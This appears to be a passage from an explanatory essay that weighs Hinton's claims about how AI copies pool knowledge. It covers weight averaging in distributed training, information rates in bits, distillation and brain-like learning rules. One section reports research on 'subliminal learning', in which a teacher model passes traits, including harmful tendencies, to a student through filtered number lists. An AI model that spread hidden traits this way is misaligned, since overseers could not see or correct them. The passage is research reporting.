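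The central program had to wait briefly to combine several copies' changes at once. In a test on chips of different speeds, merging each copy's changes as soon as they arrived lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short waiting period raised it to 37.0%.

How far copies can safely drift apart depends on the set-up. Douillard and colleagues found that averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training over slow public connections. With eight copies, perplexity rose from 18.65 when they averaged every 100 steps to 22.67 at 500 steps and 28.17 at 1,000. Over a link of 100 megabits a second, the longer intervals raised the share of time the chips spent computing from 36% to 85%, but made the model much worse.

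### Training over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of pooling over ordinary connections. In *Covenant-72B*, they report training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part, up to 20 at a time, each with eight or more powerful chips. The participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then combined their changes, which took about 70 seconds.

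They could do this only because each participant's software sent a small fraction of its changes. For each block of 4,096 weights, it sent the 64 largest changes, using two bits for each change's value and 12 bits for its position in the block. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per weight. Sending a 32-bit number for every weight would take 146 times as much data. The software added most of what it had left out to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The method comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which also describes its use in training a model with 8 billion weights over the internet.

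Since anyone could join, the organisers also had to guard against useless or dishonest contributions. A checking program applied some participants' changes to the model and tested whether they reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. It gave a negative score to anyone whose changes helped more on random text than on their assigned text, because this suggested that they had copied someone else's work. It also scaled down unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate the average.

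The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for short passages, it scored 80.6% to LLaMA-2's 84.3%. The two models differed in their data and training methods as well as in how their training machines were connected, so the effect of infrequent exchange can't be isolated from these scores. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026. The run does show that strangers' machines can pool learning at this scale.

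### Merging after training

Engineers can also train copies separately to the end and then average them once, which they call merging or "souping". This works best when the copies have learned the same task in slightly different ways, because their errors then partly cancel.

Averaging separately trained copies is less reliable for combining different skills. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, training on law raises it to 1.2, and training on medicine leaves it unchanged. The average, 1.1, keeps only half of the change from law training. Adding both changes to the original weight gives 1.2 and keeps all of it. But if training on medicine had lowered the weight to 0.8, the changes would cancel under either method and the merged model would lose both. Copies that average throughout training can adjust to such conflicts, because each round starts from weights that already include the others' changes.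 A model merged after training can adjust only if engineers train it further.

### What more copies add

The equivalence between K copies and one learner with more to read is also an objection to Hinton's argument. In a podcast quoted by CEOInterviews, he said that each copy will "benefit from the experience of all the others". That is true, but one copy that read all the same text before each update would end up with the same weights. In Douillard and colleagues' table, perplexity was 15.30 whether eight copies shared the reading or one copy did all of it, so the eight copies saved time but learned nothing extra.

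The copies also learned less than one copy could have from the same text by updating more often. In the example with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2, a single copy could lower its weight from 1.0 to 0.96 after the first share of text and, if the second gradient were still 0.2, to 0.94 after the second. Averaging lowered the weight only to 0.97, half as far. Doubling the step size would make up the difference, but a gradient gives the slope of the error only near the current weights, and a long enough step overshoots. In the experiment, making eight times as many updates lowered perplexity by 1.51. Eight copies averaging at every step achieved 62% of that gain, and DiLoCo achieved 80%.

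Engineers use the idea of a critical batch size to estimate when further copies stop being worthwhile. A batch here is all the text the copies read between two updates. Its gradient is an estimate of the gradient for text in general, with some error because no sample is perfectly typical. Averaging over more text reduces that error, but once the estimate is good, making it better hardly helps. A common approximation for the progress made per update is

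progress = maximum progress / (1 + C/B),

where B is the batch size and C is the critical batch size. A batch of one-tenth of C gives 9% of the maximum, a batch equal to C gives 50%, and a batch of ten times C gives 91%. So the first tenfold increase makes each update about 5.5 times as useful, and the next makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

Douillard and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with DiLoCo. Perplexity was 15.18 with four copies, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Going from eight copies to 64 took eight times as much text and computing and improved perplexity by 0.06. A larger model might have made better use of the extra text, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates much larger batches than standard training does. Small datasets leave less room for large batches. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, further training on 10,000 examples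 produced the lowest errors with the smaller batches.

For the largest models, "thousands" of copies is plausible. The critical batch size tends to grow during training, as the general trend in the gradient gets weaker relative to the differences between passages, and developers commonly use batches of millions of tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens is enough to give 4,000 copies one passage of 4,000 tokens each. In practice there may be fewer copies, each reading several passages, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. If each copy needs 128 chips, a cluster of 16,384 chips holds 128 copies.

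The best defence of Hinton is that saving time can make an otherwise impossible project possible. If 1,000 copies take 100 days to process 20 trillion tokens, one copy would need about 270 years. A person cannot live that long, and a thousand people who divided the reading between them could not average their brains afterwards. This supports a claim about learning per hour more than it supports Hinton's statement that averaging "is why" chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Chatbots learned that much because they were trained on so much text, and averaging let the training finish in months.

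### Bits sent and knowledge gained

Hinton often makes the comparison in bits. Notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, give his figures as trillions of bits for each exchange between copies and about 100 bits for a human sentence. With one trillion bits, the ratio is ten billion to one, far higher than the "millions" in his Bristol abstract.

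Each figure is reasonable on its own. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who can guess much of it from context, so a 20-word sentence, with about 100 letters, carries roughly 100 bits. The figure of a trillion bits for a trillion weights assumes one bit per weight. Sending each change as a 16-bit number would take 16 trillion bits, while the compression used for Covenant-72B would reduce that to about 0.22 trillion.

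But Shannon's estimate excludes whatever the reader could have predicted, whereas the figure for weights is the full size of the message, including redundancy. A copy's weight changes depend only on its starting point and the text it has read, so another copy with the same starting point could compute them from the text alone. The changes therefore cannot contain more new information than the text did.

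Covenant-72B shows how large the redundancy is. In each round, a participant with the standard settings processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps, or about 11.8 million tokens. The model's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so 18 bits are enough to identify each one, and the whole text would fit into about 212 million bits. The changes the participant sent took up nearly 16 billion bits even after 146-fold compression, about 74 times as many as the text.

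A fairer comparison is the amount of text each side takes in. A training run that processes 20 trillion tokens in 100 days takes in about 2.3 million tokens a second, or 1.7 million words. Someone listening to speech at 150 words a minute hears 2.5 words a second. Every copy benefits from all the text, so the ratio is about 700,000 to one. That is close to Hinton's "millions" and more than ten thousand times smaller than the ratio of his two bit counts. The ratio depends on how fast the whole cluster processes text, so longer messages between copies would not raise it.

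The long messages have one advantage over the text that a count of bits does not measure, which is that they save the copies work. A copy that received only the text would have to process it, whereas one that receives the weight changes gets the result of another machine's processing. Without pooling, each of the 20 participants in Covenant-72B would have needed about 20 times as much computing to process everyone's text.

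### One bit per attempt

The gap between the size of the message and the amount of information in it is widest in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds more likely. Thinking Machines argue that if the score is only right or wrong, an attempt provides about one bit of information, however many tokens it contains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts. By this count, the scores supplied about 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

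Each of its updates used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions. If copies of such a model split the attempts and averaged their gradients, they would pool about 512 bits of new feedback, or five sentences by Hinton's measure. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, exchanging uncompressed gradients would still take trillions of bits.

Thinking Machines tested the idea by keeping a model's original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest set had about 3 million. Training used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores supplied about 320,000 bits. Training the small set worked as well as training all the weights. *TinyLoRA*, a summary of research at Meta, reports that a model with 7 billion weights reached 91% on a test of school mathematics after training that adjusted just 13 numbers.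 The developers of that model's family had included data that improves mathematics in its earlier training, so the model probably had most of the skill already.

One bit per attempt is not a strict limit. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a program can provide far more by scoring every token instead of only the final answer, and that comparing a group of attempts can also yield more than one bit per attempt.

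A count of bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that ordinary training on text can provide several bits per token, while an attempt in reinforcement learning may use hundreds of thousands of tokens to yield one bit. On those figures, reinforcement learning should hardly work, and its continued success long puzzled the essay's author. Part of the explanation may be that most of the bits in ordinary text concern details such as word choice, whereas a score bears directly on whether the model solved the problem.

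## Teaching without shared weights: language, imitation and distillation

Two people cannot average their synapses, so whatever one learns from the other has to pass through behaviour.

### What can leave a brain

A brain affects the outside world almost entirely through muscles, which produce speech, writing, gestures and demonstrations. A learner perceives these, but they don't show which of the learner's synapses should change. A cello pupil sees how the teacher's bow moves but not the nerve signals behind the movement. Those signals would not suit the pupil's arms anyway, so the pupil has to find others by practice.

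Imitation can also produce the right behaviour by the wrong method, because an imitator learns only some method that fits the examples so far. Suppose a teacher simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, and a pupil concludes that one may cross out the sixes. Crossing out the nines in 19/95 also gives the right answer, 1/5. The mistake shows only with a fraction such as 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. A copied network, by contrast, has the same method as the original, including its faults.

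The listener's existing knowledge partly makes up for the slowness of language. Someone who hears the three words "whales are mammals" can work out that whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young, because they already know what mammals are like.

### The speed of speech

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud. They counted the syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. From separate collections of written text, they estimated how much information a syllable carries for someone who knows the syllable before it in the same word:

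H = −Σ p(a, b) log₂ p(b | a)

Here p(a, b) is how often syllable b follows syllable a, and p(b | a) is the probability of b once a has occurred. The next syllable carries 5 bits if 32 syllables are equally likely to come next, and 8 bits if 256 are.

The slowest speaker averaged about 4.3 syllables a second and the fastest 9.1. Information per syllable ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. But people tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the number of bits per second varies less than the speed of speech. It averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 5. Speakers reach that average at 4.9 syllables a second in a language with 8 bits per syllable, and at 8.1 in one with 4.8 bits. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the press release on the study, suggests that this may be close to the best rate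 for the brain to process language.

The figure of 39 bits a second overstates how much a listener learns. The formula takes into account only the previous syllable, but someone following the meaning can often guess the rest of a sentence. Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter accounts for such guessing. At that rate, a narrator speaking 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second.

### Ten bits a second

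That lower figure comes from Zheng and Meister (2024). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* argues that nearly all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, an estimate based on how many different results a person could have produced in a given time. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Choosing one of them takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

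| Task | Information | Time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 s | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 min | 4.9 |

Apart from the typing, these are record performances. The cube and memory contests matter because they separate taking in information from acting on it. The cuber spent about as long looking at the cube as turning it, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate.

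The figure of ten bits a second is rough. A study described in *Information Theory and Language* had 683 people guess the next character of English texts and estimated about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 in the best trials. That would put the typist at 12 to 14 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

The main objection is that the method ignores most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and a colleague later published a reply to Zheng and Meister, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (cited in Cook, 2026). The disagreement is partly about what to count. The figure measures results rather than the brain's total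 activity. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

For teaching, results are what matter. Nobody passes on their balance by talking, and Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories. A better objection is that people may learn far more through their senses than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to a narrower range of angles. If the range shrank from 180 degrees to 40, the kittens' brains gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this is one simple statistic of what the animals saw, so it does not show that learning thousands of faces, or the feel of a violin, takes as little information.

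A person who learned at 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. A training set of 20 trillion tokens has about 15 trillion words. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, that comes to 75 trillion bits, about 2,400 times as much. This gives some support to Hinton's "thousands of times more than any one person", though it compares the amount of information taken in, not the amount retained. The ratio would be lower after accounting for repetition in the training text, and higher for a person who sleeps and has a normal lifespan.

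### Distillation

Hinton expects analog computers to face the same difficulty as people, with a younger machine having to mimic the outputs of an older one. He had already helped develop a digital version of this kind of teaching, called distillation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses it to move what a large network has learned into a smaller one that needs less computation to run. The small network, or student, learns to match the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gives to every possible answer.

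A network that sorts images into classes ends by computing a score z for each class. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. In one of the paper's examples, a network is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

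| Target for the student | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Suppose an untrained student gives each class a probability of one third. Training lowers each class's score in proportion to the student's probability minus the target, so a negative difference raises the score. With the bare answer as the target, the differences are −0.67 for the BMW and 0.33 for both the truck and the carrot, so the student learns nothing about how trucks and carrots compare. The teacher's probabilities at T = 1 give almost the same differences. At T = 4, with the student using the same temperature, the differences are −0.43 for the BMW, 0.16 for the truck and 0.27 for the carrot. The carrot's score now falls further than the truck's, so the student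 also learns something about how trucks and carrots compare from a single photograph of a car.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller network trained on only the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the smaller network gained much of the benefit without seeing any shifted images.

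The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned about the digit from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. At first it missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because one adjustable constant kept its score for "3" too low. When the researchers raised that constant, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. This figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy, because they chose the new value using the test results.

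Distillation also works between networks that engineers could not merge by averaging their weights. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random weights, so their units did not match. Averaging the ten networks' predictions raised accuracy on short stretches of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%. Outputs mean the same thing in every network even when the weights do not, but the student needs training to learn from them.

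A human teacher provides much less information than these students received. Someone who points at a car and says "BMW" gives only the answer, and needs more sentences to explain what else the car resembles. But a good teacher also chooses examples to suit the pupil and responds to the pupil's mistakes, which simple distillation on a fixed set of images does not do.

### How developers use it now

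At each position in a text, a teacher language model can provide a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers who control both the teacher and the student can train the student directly on these probabilities. To save storage, Google trained its Gemma 3 models in 2025 on a sample of 256 of the teacher's probabilities at each position.

Companies that sell access to a model usually let customers see its text but few of its probabilities, and the probabilities of two models with different vocabularies can't be compared token by token. In these cases the student trains on the teacher's text. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. The students came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, whose weights don't correspond to R1's. Each student learned only from the text, as a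 person does from a textbook, but it could process all the examples in far less time than a person would need.

In another method, closer to tutoring, the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, where the teacher would have written something else. The student gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes, and on every token instead of one score for the whole answer. Alibaba used this method for smaller Qwen3 models in 2025.

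### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can learn things from a related model's text that no human reader would find there. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student model on the rest. In one experiment, the student named owls as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass those on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

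The trait generally did not pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models, the networks that developers train further to make the teacher and student. The main exception was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began from the same weights.

A short derivation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that further training changes the teacher's by a small amount v. Let J be the table of how much each output on the student's training text would change for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv, and the overlap between this direction and v is

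v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0.

So the step cannot move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the student started from other weights, its table J would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It does not establish how strong the effect will be, and it applies only loosely to a teacher whose trait comes from an instruction rather than from changed weights.

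Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number lists using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best with a small added set, while a preference for eagles transferred best with a larger one. Preferences faded when the set was too small or too large, and did not transfer at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

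The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction at the start of the model's input. Qwen's default prompt gives the model's name and maker. A student trained under that prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The same student mentioned them in 12.9% of its answers under an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to what the added weights do at the word "Qwen". They could not test whether their explanation covers the OpenAI models in the original experiments, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

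Subliminal learning falls between teaching and averaging. The student receives only text, as a person would, but it picks up the trait because its weights correspond to the teacher's. People's brains have no such correspondence, so reading random numbers written by someone who loves owls will not make a person fonder of owls.

### Knowledge held by groups

No one person knows how to build a passenger jet. The knowledge is spread among specialists in wings, engines, software and metals, and among drawings, manuals and test records. Each specialist needs to know only one part and how to work with the others. This division of labour reduces the need for teaching, because most knowledge never has to pass from one brain to another. Hinton's comparison of a chatbot with "any one person" does not account for this collective knowledge.

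Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They regard large models as a successor to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, reflects what many producers and buyers know, and a buyer can act on it without learning how the product was made. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. The later *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the article, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

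Groups of people also learn in parallel. If a training cluster takes in text 700,000 times as fast as one listener, 700,000 people listening to different speakers can keep up with it. Writing also helps, because an author writes a book once and a million people can read it. But reading it still takes each reader hours, and what the 700,000 listeners learned remains divided among them, so someone in a group may know the answer to a question without the others knowing whom to ask.

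The objection is strongest when applied to the source of the models' knowledge. One person talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would need about 190,000 years to say 15 trillion words. People produced most of the models' training text through the slow channel that Hinton contrasts with averaging, and much of it reports work that took far longer than the writing. A sentence stating that a drug halves the death rate takes seconds to read, but it may rest on a trial that lasted years. Farrell and colleagues add that developers rely on tens of thousands of people who rate models' answers.

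This gives humanity the credit for most of what the models learned, but it does not make any individual a better learner than a model. A doctor also gets nearly all of their knowledge from teachers and books. The origin of a system's knowledge also does not determine what the system can do with it. Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems were very far from matching people's ability to act in a changing world and revise their beliefs, though they allowed that an artificial system might one day do so. That part of their argument holds up less well now that models have worked on problems for days, using tools and correcting their own mistakes.

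### What one network can combine

A hospital can employ a heart specialist, a chemist and a Hungarian interpreter, but they have to explain things to one another before they can combine what they know. A language model has some knowledge of all three subjects in one set of weights. This removes the delay of finding the right colleague and the loss from putting expert knowledge into words, although the model may still fail to connect two facts it has learned. Farrell and colleagues accept much of this, and write that large models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human" and discover new connections that benefit science.

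Models now also produce results that were not in any text, such as the Navier–Stokes proof. The people who stated the problem and developed the mathematics around it still contributed a great deal. But a model can use a proof checker to find out whether an argument works, even if no person has written that argument down, so human writing no longer limits what a model can learn in fields where such checks are possible.

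The agents that found the proof worked as a group and shared ideas in writing, so it is fairer to compare them with a research community than with one mathematician. But their developer could later train a new model on the records and put the group's findings into the weights of every copy, whereas a university has to teach each new class from the beginning.

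## The learning rule: backpropagation and what the brain may do instead

Copying, averaging and distillation pass on changes that some learning rule has produced. In nearly every large artificial network, that rule relies on backpropagation. Nobody knows the brain's rule, but researchers have proposed several candidates.

### A gradient worked by hand

Two weights in a row are enough to show what backpropagation needs. An input x passes through the weight w₁ to a hidden unit, whose activity h then passes through w₂ to the output y:

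h = w₁x and y = w₂h = w₂w₁x

Let x be 1, w₁ 0.5 and w₂ 2, so that h is 0.5 and y is 1. Suppose that the right answer is 2 and that the loss, the measure of error, is ½(y − 2)². The loss then changes with y at a rate of y − 2, or −1. The chain rule gives a gradient for each weight:

- for w₂: (y − 2) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- for w₁: (y − 2) × w₂ × x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both are negative, so training raises both weights. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ becomes 2.05, w₁ becomes 0.7, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

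The gradient for w₂ depends only on the output error and the hidden unit's activity, which are available at the two ends of that connection. The gradient for w₁ also depends on w₂, because a small change in h changes the output by twice as much. In a deep network, the error signal for an early weight has to pass back through all the later weights, which a computer can read from memory.

### The biological objections

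A synapse passes signals in one direction, so an error signal travelling back from the output would need separate fibres. The synapses along those fibres would have to match the forward ones in strength, even as learning changed them. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Daniel Yamins of Stanford explained in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* that a neuron may have access to its own synaptic weights but not to another neuron's.

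Timing is also a problem. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, then sends errors backwards to change the weights while the units' activities stay fixed. Neurons have no obvious way to hold their activity fixed, and signals that reach them usually affect their firing. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* adds that under backpropagation each neuron must wait for the neurons ahead of it to pass back their errors before it can adjust its own synapses.

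A plausible rule must also be local, because a synapse can respond to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to chemicals in the fluid around it, but not directly to an error several brain areas away. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had such difficulties in mind when he wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

These objections apply to one procedure for computing the gradient. A brain might still get the gradient, or something close to it, in another way.

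### Trial and error

The simplest alternative is to change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. This needs no backward pathway, only a single score that reaches every synapse, and dopamine could carry that score.

The trouble is that one score cannot show which change deserves the credit. Suppose a trial raises w₁ in the example by 0.01 and lowers w₂ by 0.01. The output improves from 1 to about 1.015 because of w₁, but the harmful change to w₂ gets the same credit. Such mistakes cancel over many trials, but each additional weight adds noise to the estimates for all the others. If a learner scales each random change by how much it helped and averages N trials in a network with d weights, the overlap between the result and the true gradient is roughly

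√(N / (N + d)),

where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a million weights, a single trial gives an overlap of about 0.001, and it takes a million trials to reach 0.7.

Computers can run that many trials. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch by trying up to 1,048,576 random changes for each update. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation. The two networks had different designs and number formats, so the result does not show that random search is the better rule. Both models were also very weak, far from Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter for a human reader.

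The method did better at refining language models that already had most of their skill. On reasoning tasks, it was competitive with a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses backpropagation. It also lets machines pool their results with very little communication, because each can regenerate the others' random changes from shared starting numbers and they need to exchange only scores. But a brain has one set of synapses and cannot test a million versions of it on the same sentence. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that their update approaches the gradient as the random changes get smaller, so the method changes the model in much the same direction as backpropagation would.

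### Random feedback and the ImageNet test

*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) presents feedback alignment, a method that avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random weights that need not match the forward ones.

The two-weight example shows how this can work even from a bad start. Suppose the backward connection is −1, while w₂ is 2. The signal for w₁ then has the wrong sign, so w₁ falls and the output gets worse. Once w₁ drops below zero, the ordinary gradient for w₂ pushes w₂ down until it is negative too. If the steps are small, w₁ and w₂ settle near −2.43 and −0.82, whose product is 2. The forward weight w₂ now has the same sign as the arbitrary backward one, so errors push w₁ the right way.

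*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton, tested how well such rules cope with harder problems. The rules included feedback alignment and target propagation, which uses learned backward connections to compute a target activity for each layer. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, some versions were nearly as accurate as backpropagation. The team then tested the rules on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

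| Learning rule | Wrong first choice on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% |
| Target propagation, three versions | 98.3–99.4% |

Backpropagation also did badly by the standards of the time, because the team had ruled out weight sharing, the common practice of applying the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. In a brain, this would require many neurons to keep their synapses exactly equal. With weight sharing, backpropagation's error was 63.9%.

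Bartunov and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the failures, because engineers had spent years adapting network designs and settings to backpropagation, and the other rules might need similar work. Some of that work came four months later, when *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) supported sign symmetry. Under this rule, each backward weight matches only the sign of its forward counterpart, so in the example the backward weight would be 1 instead of 2. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reports that sign symmetry has approached backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases, and that newer versions of target propagation have become increasingly competitive on image tasks. According to *Diffusing Blame* (2026), work in 2020 extended a form of feedback alignment to transformers, the type of network behind language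 models.

The ImageNet result therefore no longer shows that biologically motivated rules in general fail on large images. But under sign symmetry, a backward connection still needs information about whether its forward partner excites or inhibits.

### Changing activity before weights

Another family of theories lets errors alter the activity of neurons first, and only then the synapses. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error units register the difference. For the two-weight network, the errors are

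e₁ = h − w₁x and e₂ = y − w₂h.

Before the right answer arrives, both errors are zero. If the answer then fixes y at 2, e₂ jumps to 1. The hidden unit shifts to h = 0.9, which minimises the sum of the squared errors and leaves e₁ at 0.4 and e₂ at 0.2. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own error times its own input, using only information available at the connection, so w₁ rises by 0.4 units and w₂ by 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18.

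The result depends on how strongly the output is pulled towards the right answer. Equilibrium propagation, which Yoshua Bengio's team proposed in 2017, lets a network settle, pulls the output slightly towards the right answer, lets the network settle again and compares the two states. The table shows this idea applied to the same example, with a pull of 0.01.

| Method | Hidden unit during learning | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Ratio |
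|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Slight pull towards the answer | 0.519 | 0.0190 | 0.0049 | 3.9 |
| Output fixed at the answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2.2 |

Dividing the changes in the second row by the pull gives 1.90 and 0.49, almost the same values as backpropagation. As the pull shrinks towards zero, the match becomes exact. In 2022 Laborieux and Zenke used a version of equilibrium propagation to match backpropagation on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

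Many researchers set up predictive coding to stay close to backpropagation too. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that this loses predictive coding's main benefit. They let activity settle fully before any weight changes, as in the table's last row, so the neurons first adopt the activity they should have after learning. They call this principle prospective configuration.

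Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to sound, including connections shared with smell, so the bear also expects less salmon next time. Under prospective configuration, the shared neurons become less active first. That exposes an error in the prediction of smell, and the network compensates by strengthening the connections to smell.

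Song and colleagues compared the two rules in networks that would give the same answers given the same weights, and chose the best step size for each rule. Prospective configuration learned faster in a network with 15 layers. It also did better when the network updated after every example, when examples were scarce and when the network had to alternate between two tasks. It again beat backpropagation in its largest test, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That test is much smaller than training a language model, so the advantage might not hold at larger scale.

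Some of the evidence for prospective configuration in people comes from an experiment in which participants moved a stick while a force pushed it off course. They learned to expect a push one way against a blue background and the other way against a red one. When the "blue" push later came with a red background, their response to blue changed too. A small network reproduced this with prospective configuration, because the push reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context, but not with backpropagation. Earlier researchers had explained the same behaviour with more abstract models of inference, so the match does not establish which learning rule people use.

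These theories still have the weight transport problem. In the example, the output error acts on the hidden unit with a strength of w₂, so the backward connection must equal the forward one. Song and colleagues reply that connections that start equal will stay equal, since both change by the same amount, and that gradual decay could remove initial differences. Settling also takes time, and Millidge told Quanta Magazine that someone facing a leaping tiger cannot wait for 100 rounds of it. On digital chips, settling means that each update requires a lot of computation, although newer versions that change the weights during settling are about as fast as backpropagation.

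### Prediction followed by outcome

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes learning without error units. In this account, neurons in the cortex first settle into a prediction. About a tenth of a second later the actual outcome arrives, and two-way connections spread its influence through the same neurons. The change in a neuron's activity between the two moments indicates whether it should have been more active (if its activity rose) or less active (if it fell). These changes approximate the errors that backpropagation would compute.

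The theory also includes a possible answer to the timing objection. Part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, receives many weak inputs from higher areas of the cortex, which could carry the prediction. It also receives a few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and could deliver the outcome. The rhythm of these bursts would then separate the two phases.

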